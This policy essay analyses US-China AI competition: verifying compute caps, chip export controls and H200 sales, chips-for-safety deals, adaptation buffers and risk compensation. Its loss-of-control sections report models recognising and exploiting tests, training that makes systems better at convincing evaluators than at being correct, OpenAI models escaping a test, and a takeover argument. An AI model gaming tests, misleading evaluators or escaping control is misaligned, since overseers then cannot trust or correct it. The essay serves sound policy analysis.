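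**Data-center inspections.** Inspectors could compare the work an operator declares with the most its chips could have done. A center with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a month. If the operator declares 60,000 for permitted training and 230,000 for serving customers, 10,000 chip-days, or about 3 percent, are unaccounted for. A run at the draft treaty's upper limit takes only slightly more, about 11,700 H100-days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for rules on thousands of chips working for several months, so a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would require much greater precision. A higher ceiling would be easier to verify with less intrusive checks, but would allow more dangerous models.

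Inspectors could confirm that declared work took place by rerunning part of it on a small computer cluster that both countries had secured. The cluster would need the developer's code and data, but it could be set up to report only whether the results matched, much as the missile sensor did. If the code and data leaked, the United States would probably lose more, because it is ahead and its code is worth more to China than Chinese code is to it.

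**Research audits.** Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban on certain AI research, including resident auditors, monitoring software on employees' computers and advance registration of research plans. An AI system could also read a laboratory's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained banned work. That would protect trade secrets better than human auditors would, provided both governments trusted the system. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Audits of known laboratories would not find them, and he thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would have the best chance of doing so.

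Whistleblowers can expose a violation while revealing little else, but they may be easier to find in the United States than in China. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier for a rival to monitor without inspections. American employees can already speak to journalists and members of Congress, so an American violation would probably come to light sooner than a Chinese one. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad, which Beijing might regard as recruiting spies.

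An independent inspectorate that reported only whether each country was complying could, in theory, remove the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to trust it, and that the United States reportedly used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for spying. The draft treaty lacks this protection, because its technical body would share everything it learned with both the United States and China. Instead, it guards secrets by requiring the whole council's consent for short-notice inspections of suspected sites, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives a country no right to refuse such an inspection, though no member has ever requested one.

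A limit on the growth of chip stocks might require the least exposure of the main types of cap. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count new chips as they left a small number of factories, without seeing any laboratory's code. The exposure would still be somewhat unequal, because most American chips come from Taiwan. The United States would therefore reveal little about its own industry, while China would have to open the factories it relies on to escape American export controls.

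## Export restraint and chip sales

The United States already limits China's computing power without a treaty or Chinese consent. It has controlled exports of advanced chips since October 2022, with the stated purpose of staying ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on one class of chip but still cited the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority". Export controls are the clearest balance-binding measures because they are meant to set the capability gap, while incident channels and safety tests shift it only as a side effect, if at all.

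Washington can tighten the controls, loosen them, or promise not to tighten them further.

| American step | Effect on computing power | Effect on model capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | Favors the United States, often within months | Favors the United States later, unless China builds its own chips sooner as a result |
| Loosening | Favors China once the chips arrive | Favors China after its companies train models on them |
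| Promise not to tighten | Favors China if the United States would otherwise have tightened | The same, but later |

A promise not to tighten export rules is the easiest of these measures to misjudge, because it can favor China without changing any rule. In the earlier example of rented chips, a ban on rentals raises the US-to-China ratio, counted by who uses the chips, from 6.3 to 10. A promise in October 2026 not to tighten the rules would have prevented that ban and kept the ratio at 6.3.

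### The rules at the end of 2026

Both governments changed the baseline several times during the year.

| Date | Change | Country favored in the short run |
|---|---|---|
| January 15 | The US starts considering licenses for H200 sales case by case | China |
| May 31 | The US restates that Chinese companies' foreign branches need licenses | United States, if companies had overlooked the rule |
| June | The US limits foreign access to Anthropic's newest models | United States |
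| August | China admits a limited number of licensed H200s | China, slightly |
| October 16 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Unclear |
| November 17 | Nvidia says it has stopped delivering H200s to China | United States |
| November 19 | The US restricts computing power rented abroad and chip sales to five more countries | United States |

In the November interview that AsiaOne reported, Bessent said the H200 is still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy with a license. The January rule caps the number of chips and requires the seller to certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. If that condition works, H200 sales shift the balance without slowing American developers.

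The January rule covers only deliveries within China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that Chinese companies' branches elsewhere have needed a license since November 2023, a requirement the May guidance restated. Chinese companies could still rent chips. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the November rule was written to make it harder for them to train advanced models on rented chips.

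The rule still allows some rentals without a license. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the length of the numbers processed. An H200 rates about 15,800, so a data center can provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H200s before it needs a license. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, in under seven weeks, but they are far too few to train a frontier model of 2026. Data centers linked into one system count together, which makes it harder to split a large job among many small sites.

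The same rule repealed most of a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, including its controls on exporting model weights. Officials had stopped enforcing that system in May 2025, so the repeal changed little in practice. The US government can still restrict particular models, as it did by order in June. That order let American laboratories keep using their own models but kept foreign companies from using them, whether for defense or for distillation.

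China's draft controls cover some technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. They would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas but not to foreigners who use it through a website or app, and they exempt technology that is already public. The Commerce Ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The controls would do little harm to American laboratories if Chinese methods are mostly behind theirs, but strict enforcement could reduce the worldwide use of Chinese models and so weaken China's position on that measure.

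### Orders, stockpiles and smuggling

Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for H200s and said China's own chips were probably many years behind. But Chinese companies do want the chips. By late October, mainland sellers were asking over 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

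Beijing is limiting chip orders. It wants companies to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models) and has let them import limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals could come to fewer than 200,000. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more H200s were still in Hong Kong. If CNAS's January estimate was right, the stock in Hong Kong is larger than what Chinese factories would probably make in a year, measured in equivalent chips.

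The two governments' rules may explain why the chips are in Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. US rules make it hard to send those chips to a Chinese company in Singapore or Malaysia, but they treat Hong Kong as part of China.

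The size of the stockpile is uncertain. In mid-July, the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25. Spread over the reported 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the market price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales or the stockpile is much smaller than reported. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not say why deliveries had stopped or whether they would resume.

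Smuggling may have supplied more chips than licensed trade. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment used 1.5 kilowatts, that would be about a million chips. Investigators in the US and Singapore have looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China through Southeast Asia. The case is unresolved, and some of the chips it bought may not have been smuggled, because Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers outside China.

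McGuire, the former Biden official, expects China's production of AI computing power in 2026 to equal only about 2 percent of what American companies gain that year. The Institute for Progress's range implies 2 to 5 percent. AI Frontiers estimates that China's total holdings are 8 to 11 percent of the American total. The difference suggests that China still depends heavily on imported chips, legal and illegal, though annual production and total holdings are not directly comparable.

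### Whether sales help China now or hold it back later

Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang had a commercial interest in the sales, but Brookings, which does not, makes a similar case. Opponents want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power while those laboratories have no good substitute for American chips.

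American chip sales could add to China's computing power while slowing the growth of its own production. In a hypothetical example, China makes 2 units of computing power in the first year and would double its output every year without American sales. Sales add 4 units a year, but they may also slow the growth of Chinese output to 50 percent a year because local manufacturers lose customers.

| Years | Total without sales | Total with sales that slow Chinese output | Total with sales that do not |
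|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 21.5 | 26 |
| 4 | 30 | 32.3 | 46 |
| 5 | 62 | 46.4 | 82 |

Chip sales favor China for the first four years. They favor the United States from the fifth year, but only if they slow Chinese chip production; otherwise they continue to favor China. Even a government that expects sales to slow Chinese production might refuse to sell, because an advantage that begins in the fifth year matters less if the most dangerous AI arrives in the third.

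The supporters' best evidence is the growth of the Chinese industry under the controls. By 2025, Chinese-made chips made up more than 41 percent of shipments within China, and James argues that the H200 arrived too late to win the market back. But Beijing was subsidizing its chip makers anyway, so nobody knows how much of the growth the controls caused.

Beijing's import limits are better evidence, and they support the opponents of chip sales. The limits suggest Chinese officials, too, believe unlimited imports would hurt local manufacturers. But because Beijing can stop those imports, the United States can't slow China's chip industry by selling chips to China. Beijing can admit H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserve the inference market for its own companies. American sales would then strengthen Chinese models without taking many customers from Chinese chip makers,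 as in the last column.

The effect of an American concession also depends on Beijing's policy. While 600,000 chips await Beijing's approval, a larger American quota would hardly change the balance, because Beijing's approvals, not the quota, limit supply. The quota would start to matter if Beijing relaxed its rules.

### Chips for safety

Singer describes a "chips for safety" deal in which the United States eases controls on advanced chips and China commits to stronger AI safety measures. The safety measures alone might not affect the capability balance, but the deal as a whole would. In Grieco's terms, the chips would be a side payment for a commitment that China would not otherwise make.

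Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider such a trade. According to Domino Theory, he calls the controls "an act of aggression" and notes that they didn't stop China from creating powerful AI. The US would lose little by trading away ineffective controls. However, McGuire says they have materially slowed China, and the high price of H200s suggests that they still restrict something valuable.

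Singer would reject the deal now, as American officials did in 2024, when the Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted the controls lifted. Sheehan objects that a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. Chip sales are also harder to reverse than China's commitment. If China stopped honoring it after a year, the United States could halt further sales, but the chips already delivered would keep working for years.

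Washington could reduce that risk by delivering a small batch of chips after each inspection. It could also offer rented computing power in data centers outside China, which the owner can switch off. Neither arrangement could take back a model that China had already trained. The November rule also moved American policy away from rentals, although they are the easiest form of access to withdraw.

A deal would probably also require larger US concessions than before. Beijing is already declining most of the H200s on offer, so it would be more likely to ask for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or for equipment to make its own chips. Either would shift the balance further than the H200 and make the deal harder to defend in Washington.

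### McGuire's case for pressure

In his paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, written before the May summit, McGuire considers three ways to change China's approach to AI safety. The United States could loosen its export controls and hope that China complied with an agreement. It could keep its present policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten both governments. Or it could tighten the controls until China felt so far behind that it wanted limits on American AI. McGuire recommends the third, together with a dialogue that covers safety but not export controls.

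McGuire thinks much tighter controls could increase the American lead from 8 months to 18 or 24. He does not show how he reached those figures, and the lead would take time to grow. If Chinese progress fell to half the American rate, the lead would grow by half a month each month. It would take 20 months to reach an 18-month lead and 32 months to reach a 24-month lead. Even if Chinese progress stopped, an 18-month lead would take 10 months to reach. His policy would therefore take a year or more to produce the conditions he wants, while frontier AI kept advancing.

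McGuire says any agreement today would be "impossible to verify", but he expects China to comply with a later one for fear that superior American models would detect violations. His plan therefore requires AI to make inspection much easier and American leaders to accept limits when their lead is largest. Bessent already argues that the lead is too important to risk on a pause.

Anthropic gives a different reason for tightening export controls. In a policy memo described by Domino Theory, the company argued that close competition would push laboratories in both countries to release models with less testing and make both governments reluctant to regulate. This is plausible, though Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies. Paul Triolo replied that a strategy that attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder. The effects could be worse if Chinese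 leaders feel threatened by American AI. Brundage and Werner warn that they might then cut corners or even go to war, and this warning applies most strongly to a policy intended to make them feel threatened.

Bessent told CNBC in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China had as large a lead as the United States did. But McGuire himself writes that Beijing had long sought a dialogue, so its willingness to talk is weak evidence that pressure works.

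Chinese officials, by contrast, treat export controls as part of the safety problem, and McGuire reports that Chinese companies and leaders call them the biggest constraint on the country's AI. Ending the controls would remove that grievance, but it would also narrow the capability gap without requiring China to do anything about safety. Neither side's preferred policy would leave the balance unchanged. McGuire would accept modest constraints on American AI, but only after the balance had moved further toward the United States.

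### Whether neutral agreements can survive changing controls

So far, the United States and China have kept chip controls separate from their other AI talks. The Commerce Department announced its new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The two leaders still pledged human involvement in military decisions. Greer had also kept chips out of the September discussions on the incident channel. These were easy tests of that separation, because the pledge requires little of either side and nobody has yet used the channel in a public emergency.

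A measure is more likely to last if its value doesn't depend on how far Chinese models trail American ones. A warning that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese power company's systems is just as useful whether the gap is 7 months or 18. A filter that adds 1 percent to computing costs stays cheap after a new chip rule, though a company short of chips will notice it more.

Pauses and compute caps are more vulnerable to new export controls. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, and both agree to limit growth to 50 percent a year. If new American controls then held Chinese growth to 20 percent while the United States grew at the full 50 percent, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would rise from 10 to 15.6 in two years. Both countries would have obeyed the cap, but Beijing would have good reason to leave the agreement. A durable cap would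 therefore need terms on export controls, and negotiators would have to include those terms when assessing the cap's effect on the balance.

A president may not be able to promise such terms, because Congress could tighten the rules after he had promised to leave them alone. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) lists Senate proposals to let Congress review chip licenses, track exported chips and compel allies to match American restrictions on chip-making equipment. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the wish for good relations was already holding back American controls without any written promise, and the baseline depended partly on how the talks were going.

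The governments could agree not to suspend low-cost safety measures over a dispute about chips, and to give each other notice before changing their export rules. The notice would have to be short, because companies could use it to rush orders through before a restriction began. Both governments could still tighten their controls, but the notice would keep either from mistaking a planned rule for retaliation during an emergency.

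## How much catastrophic risk can be cut without slowing frontier AI

Several measures could reduce catastrophic risk without slowing frontier AI or giving the US or China much of an advantage. They include DNA screening, incident notices, human control of nuclear launches, cheap filters on hosted models, and exchanges of basic testing methods.

People disagree about how much such measures could achieve mostly because they disagree about loss of control. Those who worry mainly about terrorists can expect a lot from these measures, while those who worry mainly about AI that nobody can stop will expect little.

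### Defenses outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the optimistic case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of it. They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing so that attacks and accidents do less damage.

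Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can build a model nobody can misuse, because harmful and harmless requests often look the same. An attacker who wants to trick an employee may ask a model to summarize someone's public profiles and write a persuasive email, and a marketer could make the same requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against the attack whichever model the attacker used. These defenses don't require slowing AI development, and better AI can strengthen them. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software.

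Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the early internet as a precedent. Self-spreading programs caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded with safer browsers, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers. But the transition was painful, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

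Governments have invested so little in resilience because it requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of organizations to act, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies by order. If governments carry on as they are, resilience will therefore remove less risk than it could.

Some forms of resilience could make loss of control more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition and open model releases, but acknowledge that both might make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Other measures, including early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, help on either view of AI. The United States and China could each adopt them without settling which danger is greater.

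### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. It argues that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

The policy researcher Helen Toner applies a similar idea to timing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She uses "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. The buffer eventually ends because the cost of matching any fixed level of AI capability falls quickly, even as the best models become more expensive. Toner compares permanent restrictions to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone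 with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium.

Suppose researchers can foresee a new hacking skill 6 months before any model has it, and open-weight models match it 4 months after the first closed model, which was Epoch AI's average for that lag in early 2026. Defenders then have 10 months to prepare before open-weight models have the skill. If hospitals need 14 months to replace their vulnerable systems, they will be exposed for 4 months.

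Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Better forecasting starts the buffer earlier and favors neither country. Delaying open release ends it later but mostly burdens Chinese companies. In the example, forecasting the skill 10 months ahead instead of 6 would protect the hospitals without delaying release.

How defenders use the time matters as much as its length. Toner's examples for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the latest AI into defensive software before attackers have equivalent models. For biology, they include stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many pathogens. The biological measures would also help against natural epidemics, so they would be useful even if the AI threat turned out to be small.

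Fixing software flaws can take longer than finding them. *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused outages. A hospital that installs a faulty fix may lose the systems it was trying to protect. Adaptation time therefore has to include testing each fix. Better AI may shorten that testing but can't eliminate it.

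Buffers could also become too short. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats, economic disruption and international turmoil arrive within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. Toner also does not expect adaptation to work well against loss of control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves.

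### Faster safety research

AI could reduce the danger of loss of control by speeding up the research meant to prevent it. In 2023 an OpenAI team had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons, or small processing units, in the much weaker model GPT-2 XL. That was more than people could realistically have written by hand, but most of the explanations were unreliable. Only a little over 1,000, about 0.3 percent, scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for how well they predicted a neuron's behavior.

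The evidence that AI speeds up AI research in general is much stronger. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report by the evaluator METR that AI had dramatically accelerated development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had before late 2025. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

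Faster safety research helps only if it gains on capability research. If dangerous AI were 24 months away and researchers needed 30 months to learn how to control it, they would be six months late.

| Speed of capability research | Speed of safety research | Dangerous AI arrives | Safety methods are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Month 24 | Month 30 |
| Doubled | Doubled | Month 12 | Month 15 |
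| Doubled | Tripled | Month 12 | Month 10 |
| Tripled | Doubled | Month 8 | Month 15 |

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, the safety methods still arrive too late. Safety research may also be harder to automate. A computer can check whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it can't easily check whether a model would stay honest when it had no sign of being monitored. A shared safety agenda could direct more people and computing power to such problems, though the chips it used would be unavailable for capability research.

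### Why loss of control may remain

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the main international review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and China was among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. The report found that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that reliable safety testing had become harder, because models more often recognized tests and exploited loopholes in them. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release. The newest models of late 2026 are even harder to oversee, partly because they solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

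Training can give an AI system the wrong goal in ways that ordinary tests miss. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Unlike the agent's mistake, which is obvious to anyone watching, this problem gets harder to notice as the system becomes more persuasive.

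Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a much stronger conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose what an AI system will end up wanting, because they grow it through training instead of designing each part. A superintelligent system with aims its developers didn't intend could kill everyone in pursuit of them. Researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but those methods would have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If this is right, adaptation fails because nobody gets to learn from the first disaster. The very low limit on training runs in the draft treaty from researchers at the same institute follows from that view.

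Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations will learn enough from small failures. If an owner told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, the owner would shut it down long before giving it more important work. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They would protect power grids and other critical systems against misaligned AI much as they would against human attackers. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI is not a normal technology just because its effects are gradual at first.

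The July 2026 break-ins support part of each argument, because OpenAI's models escaped their test but people stopped the intrusion. California has since sued OpenAI over 80 loss-of-control incidents (Linford 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*). So many incidents show that developers get chances to learn while failures are still survivable, though a stronger model might fail less visibly. Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain of disaster than the evidence allows, but Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in extending trust step by step looks less justified now that models can often tell when someone is testing them.

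Governments could reduce catastrophic risk somewhat without slowing research. Bengio and colleagues identify three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the risk: the importance of the systems it works with, the resources it can reach, and the actions people authorize it to take. An agent that can only read a power company's records is less dangerous than one that can change a generator's settings. Limiting permissions would make agents somewhat less convenient to use but would not stop anyone from training a better model. The limits would be hardest to apply inside AI laboratories, where agents need wide access to code and computing power to speed up research.

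### When safer AI leads to a harder race

Competition can cancel out the benefit of safety research. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and teach it to every company and government, yet a few years later the systems in use are as dangerous as before.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe explained how this could happen in a 2022 working paper, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* summarizes. In their model, developers trade safety against performance. When a discovery makes a given level of performance safer, each developer can accept the lower risk or push performance further to beat its rivals. Economists call the second response risk compensation. Seat belts can have a milder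 version of this effect if drivers who feel safer drive faster, but drivers are not usually racing each other.

Total risk is certain to fall only when developers can't practically push performance any further. Suppose, as an invented example, that the risk of disaster equals a system's performance multiplied by the risk per unit of performance, and that current technology limits performance to 30 units. Cautious developers raise performance until the risk reaches 20 percent, while reckless developers always go to the 30-unit limit.

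| Risk per unit of performance | Cautious developers' performance | Their total risk | Reckless developers' performance | Their total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 20% | 30 | 30% |
| 0.8% | 25 | 20% | 30 | 24% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 15% | 30 | 15% |
| 0.25% | 30 | 7.5% | 30 | 7.5% |

The first improvement, from 1 to 0.8 percent per unit, does not reduce the cautious developers' total risk, because they use all of it to build more powerful systems. It reduces the reckless developers' risk because they were already at the limit. Larger improvements help both groups. Modeling Cooperation also concludes from the full model that, surprisingly, small safety improvements may help most when companies care least about safety.

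A safety improvement can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that a safety discovery encourages research that raises the performance limit, which would shrink the benefit. In the example, if the limit rose from 30 to 40 units as the risk per unit fell to 0.5 percent, total risk would return to 20 percent.

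Risk compensation affects some measures more than others. A company that screens DNA orders blocks a dangerous purchase no matter how fast AI companies move. A method for controlling AI agents is more vulnerable to risk compensation, because the lab that receives it can use it to justify training a more capable agent sooner. Sharing this kind of safety research could therefore leave the US–China capability balance unchanged and still speed up frontier AI.

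The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on a maximum risk instead of only sharing a technique. In the example, if they set the maximum at 10 percent when the risk per unit falls to 0.5 percent, cautious developers could keep the 20 units of performance they chose before the discovery, at half the risk. They would give up the extra 10 units that the discovery made possible. Whether that counts as slowing AI depends on whether it is compared with performance before the discovery or with what developers would have chosen after it. Nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to enforce such a limit.

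Some safety research can help even when risk compensation is strong. A commenter in *Notes on risk compensation* argues that much technical safety work helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are. When they disagree, the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to proceed. Suppose five laboratories estimate the risk of a planned system at 2, 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent, and each would build it if its estimate were below 5 percent. The laboratory with the 2 percent estimate would build it. If better tests brought all the estimates to between 12 and 18 percent, none would. This is a good reason to exchange testing methods, though it assumes the laboratories believe the tests.

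AI firms already face pressure to spend less time on testing. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which market structure affects how firms balance speed and safety. In August 2026 the campaign group ControlAI relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models had crossed danger thresholds. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, the company had just said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. The team's breakup does not prove that testing got worse, since other staff may have taken over its work.

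### Agreements that ask little

Governments usually keep their international agreements. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that this is because states tend to sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, so they have little to gain by cheating. If so, their record of compliance is less encouraging for US–China promises on AI than it might seem.

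Downs and colleagues compared judging agreements by compliance to the reasoning of a school board member who cuts rehearsals, counts the mistakes at concerts and finds that the orchestras still make very few. The orchestras may simply have switched to easier music. Judging an agreement likewise requires knowing how hard it was to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore look at its depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Comparing a measure with the same baseline shows whether it shifts the US–China capability balance.

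In a simple model of trade, deeper agreements are harder to enforce because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. If two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. The deepest reduction that any threat can sustain is about 37 percent, and it requires the threat of permanent retaliation.

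Many well-known treaties were shallow by this standard. The US–Soviet SALT II agreement reduced the number of launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Countries made most of their reductions in ozone-damaging chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, which limited them. The Washington Naval Treaty required much more of its members, and they broke it more often. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit of 33,000 tons by nearly 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced.

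The pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches changes very little, since neither government is known to want anything else. An incident channel changes more if it leads governments to disclose accidents they would otherwise have hidden. DNA screening changes even more for companies that would not otherwise have screened their orders, but governments have little reason to cheat, because neither gains much from letting terrorists buy dangerous material.

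An agreement can therefore reduce risk substantially with little enforcement if its members have no good reason to cheat. Downs and colleagues accept this for problems of coordination. Their warning applies more to safety rules that would make a leading laboratory give up a large advantage. Even if governments reported incidents on time for ten years, we would learn little about whether they would obey a strict limit on dangerous training. An agreement can also be worthwhile without perfect compliance. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the ban on biological weapons probably reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs despite large Soviet violations, since scientists could not openly admit to working on them.

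### An illustrative estimate

A weighted average shows how much these disagreements matter. We divide 100 units of total catastrophic risk among misuse by non-state actors, accidental escalation, loss of control, and deliberate use by states, then estimate how far neutral measures could reduce each part without slowing the frontier. All the numbers are invented.

| Danger | Share of the risk | Reduction | Units removed |
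|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 25 | 60% | 15 |
| Escalation | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Loss of control | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| State use | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 24 |

Biosecurity experts thought a full package of safeguards could remove roughly nine-tenths of the epidemic risk added by AI. The 60 percent reduction in misuse is lower because their package included closed weights and did not cover cyberattacks. The 40 percent reduction for escalation is based on somewhat less success than the 1972 agreement, after which dangerous naval encounters fell by 60 percent. The 10 percent reduction for loss of control reflects better tests and limits on what agents may do, but not a solution to the underlying problem.

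If misuse made up 60 units of risk and loss of control only 15, the same measures would remove 41.5 units instead of 24. The measures cut misuse risk by 60 percent and loss-of-control risk by 10 percent, so each unit moved from loss of control to misuse adds half a unit to the total removed.

The next table changes one reduction at a time by up to 30 percentage points, using the first set of shares.

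| Reduction changed | Lower value | Total removed | Higher value | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (60%) | 30% | 16.5 | 90% | 31.5 |
| Escalation (40%) | 10% | 21 | 70% | 27 |
| Loss of control (10%) | 0% | 19 | 40% | 39 |
| State use (0%) | 0% | 24 | 30% | 28.5 |

With the first set of shares, the result depends most on how much the risk of loss of control is reduced. Each additional percentage point of reduction removes half a unit of risk, twice as much as a point on misuse. Raising the reduction from 10 to 40 percent would do more than eliminating misuse. With the second set, misuse would matter most. The best investment is therefore research on controlling AI if one accepts the first set, or DNA screening and faster software repairs if one accepts the second.

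Risk compensation could reverse some of the gains. If developers used better control methods only to move faster, so that the risk of losing control did not fall, the measures would remove 19 units of risk. If the faster race increased the risk of losing control by 20 percent, the measures would remove only 9 units.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this as a basis for policy. They argue that AI risk has no useful record of similar past events and no precise model, so the probabilities are personal judgments that can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to treating 24 percent as a forecast, but the calculation still helps show which disagreement changes the answer. For example, if loss of control posed no risk, the other dangers would total 50 units and the measures would remove 19 of them, or 38 percent.

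### What expert estimates suggest about the shares

Expert surveys put loose limits on the shares. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The last column counts AI as loss of control and engineered pathogens as misuse, leaves out the other dangers, and applies reductions of 10 and 60 percent.

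| Group and outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Combined reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, catastrophe | 12% | 3% | 20% |
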